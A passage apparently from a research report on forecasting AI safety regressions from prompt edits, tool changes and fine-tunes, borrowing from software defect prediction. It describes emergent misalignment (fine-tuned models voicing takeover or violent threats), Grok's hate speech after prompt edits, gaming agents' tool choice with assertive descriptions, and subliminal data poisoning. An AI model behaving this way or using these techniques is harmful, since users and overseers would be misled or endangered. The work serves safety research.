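| JITLine | Twelve standard features and the words in the changed code | 0.792 |
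| KG-Commit | Project history, code structure, text and surrounding files | 0.809 |

Logistic regression did worse on average with all twelve standard features than with the number of added lines alone. The drop was largest in Zookeeper and Zeppelin, the two projects with the fewest commits. DeepJIT also had its lowest scores in the three smallest projects. This is a warning for AI teams, because even Zookeeper had 342 defect-inducing commits to learn from, while the invented team had only 40 regressions in its year.

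Random forests can combine features more flexibly, and they did benefit from the full set. JITLine, a random forest that also counts the words in the changed code, did better still. JIT-Fine, a 2022 method, combines hand-made features with a language model pre-trained on code, but Hesamolhokama and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

LApredict's probabilities also compare well with those of the deep networks. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies on commits from two projects, Qt and OpenStack. The gap was 3% and 9% for LApredict, 8% and 12% for a method that uses a pre-trained language model, and 33% and 35% for DeepJIT. However, only 8% of the Qt commits were defective, so even a model that gave every commit a probability of 8% would have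 had almost no gap.

### A harmless-looking file move

KG-Commit had the highest AUROC because it uses information from beyond the commit itself. It maintains a three-layer graph of the whole project. The core layer links commits to their authors and files, and links each file to the files whose code it imports. A second layer holds each file's syntax. A text layer links commits to the words in their messages and changed code, and gives each word a risk score based on the earlier commits that contained it.

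Hesamolhokama and colleagues give the example of a commit that moves `Config.java` without changing its contents. The commit looks harmless by the usual measures of size, but `ApiServer.java`, which it doesn't change, still imports `Config.java` from the old location. KG-Commit records in its graph which files import which, so its description of the move can include the unchanged files that depend on `Config.java`.

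Adding information about surrounding files raised KG-Commit's average macro-F1, a score that combines precision and recall for both harmful and harmless commits, from 0.681 to 0.704. The text layer made a bigger difference, raising the median score from 0.552 to 0.644 in a separate comparison with a simpler version of the method, while the syntax layer added little. KG-Commit's lead over JITLine in AUROC could be due to chance (p = 0.067). It also takes about 1.3 seconds per commit, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for JITLine, though this hardly matters when commits arrive hours apart.

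The same kind of fault is easy to create in an agent. If a developer renames a tool from `find_order` to `search_orders`, and the system prompt still tells the agent to call `find_order` before issuing a refund, the faulty instruction is in text that the developer didn't edit.

### Counterparts in prompts and tools

The table gives a counterpart for each of the five groups, and a sixth for the surrounding context that KG-Commit adds. "Supported" means an experiment or a documented incident involving an AI system suggests that the feature matters. "Contradicted" means the evidence goes against the way software researchers use the feature. "Untested" means the case for the feature rests on the analogy with software. Even the supported features have not yet been shown to work in a predictor trained on safety outcomes.

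| Group | Prompt feature | Evidence | Tool feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Words added and removed | Contradicted | Words changed in descriptions | Contradicted |
| Diffusion | Spread of the edit across kinds of instruction | Untested | Number of tools changed, and of agents that use them | Untested |
| Purpose | Reason for the edit; whether it adds, removes or rephrases | Untested | New write access, edited description, relaxed approval or supplier update | Supported for access and descriptions, otherwise untested |
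| History | Number and dates of earlier edits | Untested | Number and dates of earlier changes to the tool | Untested |
| Author experience | Author's earlier edits; whether anyone approved this one | Approval supported by one incident, experience untested | Whether the team or a supplier made the change | Untested |
| Context | Conflicts with instructions that the edit left alone | Supported | Other tools on the list, and their order | Supported |

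A fine-tune has a training dataset instead of edited lines, so it needs different features.

### Whether a few lines can outweigh a long rewrite

PolitiFact reported that in July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and expressed antisemitic views in its replies on X. According to xAI, which develops Grok, the update responsible had added eleven old instructions, totaling fewer than 200 words. The company experimented with different parts of this text and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One line described the bot as unafraid to offend politically correct people, another instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third instructed it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

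The three lines contain 55 words. Routine updates to other prompts are far larger. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude. On average, each new version added or removed a total of 1,319 words in the Sonnet prompts and 1,424 in the Opus prompts. A predictor that ranked changes by word count would rank a typical Sonnet update far above the whole Grok update, which was about a seventh of the size.

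xAI's account warrants caution because the company gave no figures for how much each line contributed, and it was also deliberately editing Grok's instructions around the same time. PolitiFact reported an update to the public system prompt over the 4 July weekend, and Fortune (2025) quoted a programmer who said that xAI had changed the prompt on Monday 7 July. Those edits may have contributed too. Either way, xAI evidently believes that short edits have large effects, because its repairs were also short. Willison (2025), in a 15 July post about a later fix to Grok 4, judged that the most relevant change was a single new line telling the model to rely on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

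A single incident doesn't show that the size of a change is useless for predicting regressions, since small code commits also cause bugs. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) provides a better test. Ten models chose between two tools that did the same thing but had different descriptions. Each pair appeared in both orders, giving 1,316 test cases. In one comparison, the researchers added an assertive cue to one description, such as a sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective available and should be called whenever possible. The models correctly used the tool with the cue in 81.8% of cases and the one with the original description in 7.3%. In another comparison, a language model had rewritten the whole description to make it longer. The gap was much smaller, with 48.1% for the longer description and 39.0% for the original.

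The assertive cue therefore had a much larger effect than the longer rewrite. The experiment measured which tool the models chose, not whether they behaved safely, but it is the most direct evidence that word count is a poor predictor of how much an edit will change behavior. A team should not approve a change just because it is small, since that rule would also have passed Anthropic's damaging instruction to keep answers brief. Large edits may still be riskier on average, because they give a developer more chances to write something harmful, so the word count is still worth recording.

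A better measure might be the number of lines with emphatic words, such as "never", "must not" and "required", that an edit adds or removes, sorted by topic. Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 such lines in 407 system prompts, including 639 about the use of tools and 56 about harmful content. Whether this count predicts safety regressions is untested.

### Edits to descriptions, permissions and approval rules

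Faghih and colleagues also found that the effects of some edits depend on the model. Adding a short sentence to a tool's description saying that the tool was maintained led GPT-4.1 to favor it by 75.4% to 15.7%, but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A record of a tool change should therefore include the model that will read the description, because the same edit may need a new assessment when the team switches models.

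The order of the tools mattered even when their descriptions were identical. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. Moving a tool up the list changes no words, just as moving `Config.java` changed no lines of code. If an agent has one tool that archives a customer's account and another that deletes it, editing either description or reordering the tools could plausibly lead to more deletions. This harm is an inference, because the tools in the experiment were interchangeable.

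These edits were designed to promote a tool, but edits meant to help the agent can also backfire. Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *AT-AT*, tested several automatic methods for improving tools on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They ran each test task 30 times with the original tools and 30 times with the edited ones. Their own method raised the share of telecom tasks that the agent completed by 7.25 percentage points, while an adapted version of DRAFT, an older method that rewrites descriptions, significantly lowered that share. In the shop, the agent did worse with every set of edited tools than with the originals, though these differences were all small enough to be due to chance. The study measured task completion rather than safety, but it shows that the purpose of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect.

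Developers have good reason to edit tool descriptions. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a study of 856 tools in which 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. Improving the descriptions raised the median success rate but also made agents take more steps.

The comparisons of models with and without tools support treating new access as a warning sign, but a typical permission change, such as letting a tool edit records it could previously only read, may have a much smaller effect than adding tools. The most useful entry is probably a list of the actions the change newly allows, noting which ones the agent cannot undo.

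When a change relaxes approval rules, the record should say which actions need approval before and after the change, and the team should decide in advance whether to count attempted or completed actions. Suppose an agent tries to issue a wrong refund in 1% of conversations and staff stop nine out of ten of these attempts. If the team removes the approval step, the agent tries just as often, but ten times as many wrong refunds go through. The team will label this change a regression only if it counts completed refunds.

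Updates by outside suppliers are easy to miss, because nobody on the team submits them. As Ravichandran and colleagues point out, many agents share the same tools, and a supplier's change to a tool reaches all of them. The team can store a copy of each supplier's tool description, compare it with the current one every day and log any difference as a change. This won't catch a change in what a tool returns if its description stays the same. In one of the telecom tools, for example, a useful improvement was to return the customer's remaining data as well as the usage and the limit. To detect such changes, the team would have to send the tool a few fixed requests regularly and compare the answers.

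### What change logs can contain

Every feature depends on which text the team saves, and a prompt file may hold only part of what the model reads. Patsakis and colleagues compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with versions that outsiders had extracted from the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the extracted ones 20,215, and most of the additional text was about tools. Nobody has confirmed that the extracted versions are accurate, but the difference shows how much text could be missing from a log. A team should compute the features from the complete text that the model receives before and after each change.

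The purpose of a prompt edit is harder to recover. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida et al., 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Only 204 of the 931 commit messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were no more specific than "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". That leaves 62 commits, about 7%, with a useful description. JITLine and KG-Commit learn from the text of changes, but a predictor for prompts would learn little from messages like these. It would be better to have developers choose a purpose from a short list when they submit an edit.

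The type of edit is visible in the text, but classifying it takes judgement. Tafreshipour and colleagues classified 30.1% of edits as additions, 25.5% as modifications that changed the meaning, 17.4% as rephrasings and 8.8% as removals. When two of the researchers independently classified the same sample, their labels overlapped by 65%. A developer may also sincerely describe an edit as a rephrasing when the model will treat it as a new instruction.

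To measure the diffusion of a prompt change, a team could use kinds of instruction in place of files. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, used a language model to divide 57,640 prompts into instructions of 42 kinds, such as a role, an intended audience or a description of the input. In a check of 100 prompts, 89.8% of the labels for these kinds were correct. The entropy formula stays the same, with pₖ as the share of changed words that belong to kind k. The 42 kinds come from prompts for single, repeatable tasks, so an agent would need additional kinds for approvals and permissions.

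Conflicts between new and old instructions are the closest equivalent to KG-Commit's context. Anthropic concluded that its brevity instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes, which is the main reason to mark this feature as supported. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 edits that introduced an inconsistency. In one prompt, a developer asked for chapters of a meaningful length and, further down, asked the model to keep it short. People read only the 205 edits that a language model had flagged as suspicious, and the model may have missed other conflicts.

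Simple word searches for conflicting instructions flag too many prompts to be useful. Patsakis and colleagues found language about both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of their 407 prompts, but this doesn't prove that the instructions contradict each other. A feature present in 70% of prompts does little to separate risky edits from safe ones. The team should instead record whether the edit created a new conflict.

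History and author experience may carry little information in some settings. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,110 files of standing instructions for Cursor, an AI code editor. Developers never changed 67.3% of the files after creating them, and 95.8% had a single contributor, so the number of contributors barely distinguishes one file from another. However, most of the files came from small hobby projects, and a company whose staff edit a shared prompt every week should see more variation.

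In the same study, only 19.4% of the commits that modified an instruction file changed nothing else, and 39.8% changed more than ten files. A team that logs only the prompt edit could blame it for a regression caused by a code change, so the record should list everything released at the same time.

It may be unclear who wrote a prompt. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, found that only 5 of 67 public prompt collections gave any authorship information. A company's version history would show who submitted each edit, but perhaps not which colleague or language model drafted it. Li and colleagues also found that 10.1% of 24,800 prompts were exact duplicates, so a developer who corrects one copy may leave the others unchanged.

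Whether someone else approved the edit may matter more than the author's experience. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. This is only one incident, and xAI had a reason to blame an individual, but approval is easy to record.

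The repository studies provide very little evidence about which edits do harm. Tafreshipour and colleagues could run suitable tests on only seven of 101 projects with documented prompt changes. The edit had its intended effect in four, no visible effect in two and an unintended effect in one.

### Two worked records

Suppose the team runs a customer service agent for an online shop. The agent can already change orders, but a staff member has to approve each change. On 3 March, a developer edits the system prompt to make replies shorter. On 10 March, another developer changes the order tool's configuration to save staff time.

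| Field | Prompt edit, 3 March | Tool change, 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Removes "Ask the customer to confirm before you change an order." Adds "Settle each request in one short reply whenever you can." | Lets the tool cancel orders; drops staff approval below 50 euros; rewords two lines of the description |
| Size | 10 words added, 10 removed | 4 lines changed |
| Diffusion | Two kinds of instruction; entropy 1.0 | Three kinds of setting; entropy 1.5; one tool, used by three agents |
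| Purpose | Shorter replies | Less work for staff |
| Type | Removal and addition | New write access, relaxed approval, edited description |
| History | 12 earlier edits, the last 5 days ago | 2 earlier changes, the last 90 days ago |
| Author and approval | 40 earlier prompt edits; a colleague approved it | First change to this tool; nobody else approved it |
| Released at the same time | Nothing | A new version of the website |
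| Checks left before the agent changes an order | Staff approval | None below 50 euros |

The prompt edit has an entropy of 1.0 because half of the changed words belong to a rule about confirmation and half to a rule about reply length. For the tool, one line concerns access, one concerns approval and two concern the description, which gives shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

Both changes would rank near the bottom of the team's list by size, but the last row is more worrying. The prompt edit removes the customer's confirmation but leaves staff approval in place. A week later, the tool change removes staff approval for small orders, so the agent can now cancel a 30-euro order without anyone confirming it. To fill in this row, the team has to compare each change with parts of the system that the developer didn't touch. A script can read the approval settings, but a person or a language model has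 to notice that the deleted sentence was also a check.

The team probably can't use all these fields at once. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten positive cases per feature, so 40 regressions a year allow only four features. Four reasonable ones to start with are the number of words changed, whether the change adds write access, the number of checks left and whether anybody approved the change. The team should still store the complete prompt and tool settings before and after every change, so that it can compute other features once it has more labels.

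## Forecasting what a fine-tune will do

Forecasting what a fine-tune will do means estimating from the training dataset whether the new model will misbehave more than the current one, ideally before training starts. Researchers have built and tested several methods for this on AI systems, so the evidence doesn't depend on the analogy with software. However, much of it comes from small models or from datasets made for the purpose.

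### Harmless-looking data

Reading the dataset and rejecting anything harmful misses many of the problems a fine-tune can cause. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model then talked about harming people and taking over the world when asked unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow fault makes a model misbehave broadly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and some open models. In one test, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

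In subliminal learning, a model with some trait, such as a fondness for pandas, generates data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on this data picks up the trait. Even a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong with the data. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built datasets of this kind, using people and language models to screen out anything connected with the trait. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on a dataset meant to carry a preference for Ronald Reagan raised the share of answers naming him as a favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%, although a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o had both put the risk at zero. A team should therefore record which model wrote its training data.

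Ordinary data can also weaken a model's refusals, as Fraser and colleagues found, but not in every model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 100 school mathematics problems, then graded their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5 (most harmful). With the same data and training method, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10. A forecast based only on the dataset would predict the same change for both models, so it would be wrong about at least one.

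### What counts as a regression in Alignment Forecasting

Chen and colleagues ran the largest test of forecasting so far. It covers 17 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Qwen3.6-27B, and 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each. Ten datasets each teach one fault in one field, such as flattery in business advice or invented statistics in medical answers. A language model filtered these examples, keeping only those that a safety reviewer would probably not flag. Six datasets contain accurate questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training conversations, and ten of those 16 have faulty examples mixed in.

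The 16 failure modes include deception, sycophancy, power-seeking, helping with dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. For each failure mode, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions. Each question has four answers, and exactly one shows the failure. A model answers every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

A case consists of one model, one dataset and one failure mode. It counts as a regression only if it passes both parts of a rule. First, the rise in bad answers must be statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two versions question by question and so allows for some questions being harder than others. Second, the average rise must exceed

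τ = μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rises that the same model shows after fine-tuning on the six accurate datasets. The researchers chose K separately for each model, so that on average no more than 5% of held-out harmless cases would cross the threshold.

Suppose harmless fine-tuning raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The threshold is 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0 point. A dataset that raises the rate from 3.0% to 4.5% causes a regression if the rise is also statistically significant, but one that raises it to 3.8% does not. The threshold matters because, with 200 questions, a rise of only half a point can be significant.

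The rule still lets some tiny effects through, because the threshold is close to zero for very stable models. On datasets other than the six accurate ones, 15% of the regressions were rises of less than one point. Removing or relabelling the small rises hardly changed the results. When Chen and colleagues simulated asking the questions again, only 2.2% of the labels changed, but the simulation didn't cover differences between training seeds.

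A team could copy this rule, but it would have to run six harmless fine-tunes of every base model it uses. It could then reuse the thresholds for later fine-tunes until it switched to a new base model or training method.

### Four signals and a logistic regression

The forecaster starts by having GPT-5 examine the dataset with search and sampling tools. GPT-5 typically reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some examples, and scores how coherently the data push a model towards each failure. The forecaster combines these scores with two numbers that don't depend on the dataset.

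| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| α | How often this failure emerged in the fine-tunes used for training the forecaster | +0.96 |
| γ | How coherently the data push towards this failure | −0.50 |
| B | The highest such score for any of the 16 failures | +2.40 |
| b | How often the model already gives the bad answer before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

Each signal enters as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. The forecast probability is

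p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

The probability p is 12% when all four signals are average. It rises to 48% if the dataset scores one standard deviation above average on both γ and B, and to 71% if the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average.

The large weight on B comes from emergent misalignment, in which a dataset that produces one failure tends to produce several. B has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that appear. The negative weight on γ is an artefact. B is the highest of the γ scores, and the two are so closely correlated (0.97) that the regression can't separate their effects, so the weight isn't evidence that pushing towards a failure makes it less likely. Dropping γ leaves the forecasts as good as before. The small negative weight on b is probably also an artefact, because a model that starts with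 more bad answers has less room for a rise.

Logistic regression gave the best forecasts for the strongest models, although random forests beat it on software commits. Chen and colleagues trained the forecaster on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest. More flexible methods did better on the weak models, but their AUROCs on the strong ones were 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression.

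Most teams would struggle to get enough training data. The regression model was trained on 2,336 cases, 574 of which showed a regression, and its performance levelled off at about 1,000 cases. The invented team has only 40 regressions a year across all kinds of change. Each fine-tune would provide up to 16 labels, one for each failure mode, which would help, although labels from the same fine-tune are far from independent.

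### How much the forecasts improve on a constant guess

The test has 426 cases, all with new models and new datasets, and 95 of them are regressions. Always predicting the base rate of 22.3% would give a Brier score of 0.223 × (1 − 0.223) = 0.173. The forecaster's score is 0.134, which is 23% lower.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | varies |
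| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| α alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| α and b, without reading the data | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression on all four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Chen and colleagues tried 17 frontier models as forecasters, and all of them did worse than forecasts based on how common each failure mode is. Models were even worse at forecasting their own behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.448. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases well when given the four signals, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its Brier score was worse than that of a constant guess.

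Reading the data is more useful than the overall Brier score suggests. The score improves from 0.173 to 0.148, and nearly two-thirds of that improvement comes from signals that ignore the dataset. But a developer choosing among datasets and worried about sycophancy gets no help from α, which is the same for all of them. Within a single failure mode, α alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, α and b together reach 0.70, and adding the two scores from reading the data raises this to 0.79.

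The forecaster is much weaker at distinguishing between models. Only b depends on the model, and its effect is small and uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe the system as mostly estimating how hazardous a dataset is. It would probably have trouble predicting the effect of the mathematics problems that damaged Qwen but not Llama.

The 426 cases also come from only 27 fine-tunes on nine datasets, six of which are versions of the same public collection, so the test is effectively smaller than it looks. When the researchers repeated the test with 200 random divisions of the models and datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. A team trying the method on a few of its own fine-tunes should expect results to vary at least as much.

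Its probabilities would also be too high for most product teams, because about a quarter of the training cases were regressions. A team with a true base rate of 2% would have to subtract about 2.8 from s, assuming the signals worked equally well there. The forecast of 48% would become 5.5%, and 71% would become 13%.

A team that can pay for some training can also fine-tune weaker models on the same data and show a frontier model how they behaved. When Chen and colleagues gave frontier models this information, AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, so a single inexpensive fine-tune may provide much of the benefit.

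### From multiple-choice questions to conversations

Choosing a sycophantic answer from a list differs from flattering a user over a long conversation. Chen and colleagues examined this difference indirectly by using the forecasts to clean a dataset. They took 1,000 conversations from the public UltraChat collection, removed the 244 that their system flagged as risky, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. They then had GPT-5.5 hold 1,500 simulated conversations of up to 30 turns with each version and grade how concerning that version's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

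The original GPT-4.1 scored 2.82, compared with 2.95 after training on all the conversations and 2.91 after training on the cleaned set. The 0.04 difference between the two fine-tunes could easily be due to chance, and so could the rise after training on the full dataset. UltraChat probably contained too little harmful material for the cleaning to make a visible difference. There is therefore no good evidence yet that the forecasts work in open conversation, though this result doesn't show that they fail there.

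Cleaning the data had mixed results on the multiple-choice questions too. For Qwen3.5-4B, removing the risky conversations cut the average rise in bad answers from 2.1 to 0.9 percentage points, while removing 244 conversations at random made the rise larger. For GPT-4.1, random removal worked better than removal based on the forecasts.

### Injecting the data into an untrained model

A forecaster can also look at a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. This might reveal patterns that someone reading the data would miss, but it requires access to the model's internals, which suppliers of closed models rarely provide.

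The method of Wang and colleagues, whose name for the forecasting task is Data2Behavior, imitates training without changing any weights. It first runs the model on the n training examples and averages the hidden state at the last token of each:

h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.

It does this separately for every layer. The model then answers test questions while the method adds a multiple of this average to its hidden state a:

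a′ = a + ch.

The coefficient c sets the strength of the injection. The forecast is the share of bad answers the model gives under injection. On Qwen3-14B, forecasting took about 450 seconds of compute, while fine-tuning took 1,700 to 2,500 seconds.

The table shows the forecasts for Qwen3-14B. The first four datasets carry a hidden preference, and the rate is how often the model names the preferred thing as its favourite. For the last four, the rate is how often the model gives an unsafe answer.

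| Training data | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
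| Insecure code | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The forecast gets the direction right in seven of the eight cases, but the way c was chosen makes this less impressive. Wang and colleagues write that they selected the "best result" for c between 0 and 8, and they give no rule for choosing c without knowing how the fine-tuned model behaved. They therefore seem to have picked it after seeing the outcome, which a team making a real forecast couldn't do. The choice greatly affects the forecast. With four of the Reagan examples, the forecast is 15.6% when c is 1, 17.6% when c is 2, and zero when c is 3, because a strong injection makes the model produce nonsense.

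The published figures are best read as an upper limit on the method's accuracy. Even so, the four safety forecasts miss the true rate by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. The two code datasets damaged safety the most but received the lowest forecasts. Injecting random numbers lowered the unsafe rate to 35.7% instead of raising it, so the average hidden state probably carries some information about risk. A fair test would choose c on one group of datasets and use the same value on another.

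### Persona vectors and risk scores for single examples

Persona vectors, a method that researchers from Anthropic and several other institutions published in 2025, measure one named trait at a time. The model answers questions under an instruction to show the trait, such as sycophancy, and again under an instruction to avoid it. The difference between the average hidden states in the two sets of answers gives a direction, v. For n training examples, the forecaster calculates

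ΔP = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · v̂,

where aᵢ is the average hidden state over training answer i, aᵢ′ is the same average over the model's own answer to that question, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. A large positive ΔP means that the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do. The researchers found that this number was strongly correlated with how much of the trait appeared after fine-tuning. There is no injection strength to tune, but the method can only warn about traits that somebody has thought to name.

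Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, score individual training examples by how they would change the model's weights. They first fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful answers and train another to prefer safe ones. The change in weights in each copy gives a danger direction, d, and a safety direction, s. The risk score of example z is

R(z) = Σ uₘ(z) · (dₘ − sₘ),

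where uₘ(z) is the change that a single training step on z would make to weight matrix m. The method scales all three to length 1 and then adds up the result over the matrices. An example scores high if training on it would move the model towards the harmful copy and away from the safe one.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in two ordinary public datasets, took 1,000 examples from each of five levels of risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the model trained on the riskiest group gave harmful answers to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% for the other four groups. The groups came out in the right order in 10 of 12 such experiments. With each of the five older methods, the order was right in at most one of six experiments.

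Scores computed on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen also correctly ordered the groups for a version four times as large, with rates falling from 29% in the riskiest group to 2% in the safest. A team could do the scoring on a small model. But the results depend on which version of the weights the calculation starts from. With a less suitable version, the rate for the riskiest group fell from 71% to 38% and the groups were no longer in the right order. The method also ranks individual examples without estimating the probability that the whole dataset will cause a regression. A team would need data from past fine-tunes to convert the scores into that probability.

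### When the path of training curves

A risk score based on one training step assumes that later steps continue in much the same direction. Springer and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt this. For a small change Δθ in a model's weights, the loss of safe behaviour is roughly

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to changes in the weights. Only a few directions have much effect. Fine-tuning on mathematics may start out at right angles to all of them and still curve towards them later. Under the paper's assumptions, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of the training time t. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by about 16. The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes that the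 path does curve this way, so it explains how a harmless-looking start can go wrong but not how often this happens.

The researchers turned F into an overlap score,

O = (Pw)ᵀ F (Pw),

where w lists the changes that fine-tuning made to a block of weights and P is a random projection that shortens this list to 4,096 numbers. The score needs w, which exists only after fine-tuning. It is therefore not a forecast from data, although a team could use it to decide which finished models to test first.

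In tests on seven datasets and two small models, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from benign ones when training updated all the weights. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that another method had selected as risky. The score had no clear relationship with harm when training used LoRA, a very common technique that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

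### Good examples in the wrong context

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was right in its own setting, then tested them in settings where the same advice would be wrong. One dataset recommended keeping and sharing research data, and its test questions were about app users' personal data. Another described choosing animals for breeding by sex, and its test questions were about people at work.

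Fine-tuning raised the models' rate of misaligned answers from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31% on the privacy questions, and from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% on the questions about gender equality. On the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models exceeded 2%, so a team that relied on those questions would have missed the problem.

A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the individual examples, and the Alignment Forecasting system would probably give such a dataset a low score because it screens for harmful patterns. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help. Adding 50 good answers about users' privacy returned the rate to its original level, but a team would have to know that privacy was at risk to choose those examples.

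Bakman and colleagues conclude that inspecting training data is a poor way to predict whether a model will be aligned after training. Their experiments are a hard test for inspection, because they wrote the training and test questions to resemble each other. They found a milder effect using Dolly, an existing public dataset. Training on 391 Dolly examples that asked the model to pick the best or worst option from a list led to more unfair judgements about groups of people than training on 391 random examples.

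The proposed cause might also help with forecasting, because the research-data questions and the privacy questions already produced similar hidden states before fine-tuning. A team could keep a broad set of sensitive questions, compare their hidden states with those of each new dataset, and test most thoroughly on the questions that are closest to the dataset. This method has not been tested in practice.

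### Training for too long

The same data can be safe or harmful depending on how long the model trains on it. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently more misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

The researchers also tested versions saved during training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40 with no significant sign of broader misalignment, which appeared soon after. Five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment had an earlier version that had learned at least 90% of the task without the misalignment. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't offer intermediate versions, so the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This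 removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

Stopping training early worked less well for models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none had a checkpoint that had learned 90% of the task and was still aligned. This is probably because the alignment test includes questions about safety and harm, so it partly measures the dangerous behavior the models were trained to learn. With this dataset, the content of the data largely determines whether the model becomes misaligned.

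For insecure code, a forecaster would also need to know the number of training steps, the learning rate and the model size, none of which is among the four signals in Alignment Forecasting. Chen and colleagues used one fixed set of training settings for each model, so their data can't show whether a shorter run would have avoided a regression. A team should log these settings for every fine-tune and record any change to them, even if the dataset stays the same.

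### Agents that stay careful after further training

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety is not easily lost in agents, although most of these studies give the impression that it is. The experiments used 144 simulated tasks in which the request is usually legitimate but a careless agent could do damage. In one, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and the agent has to realise it should keep the important ones.

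Plaut expected four open models to start out safe and to get worse with training for helpfulness. In fact they were already unsafe, because they tended to act at once instead of first gathering information. Plaut therefore trained them for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the gain in safety survived:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help),

where S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_help is the score after training for helpfulness alone, and S_safe is the score after training for safety alone. If these last two scores were 1.0 and 2.0, a persistence of 84% would mean a score of 1.84 after both stages. The average in the experiments was 84%.

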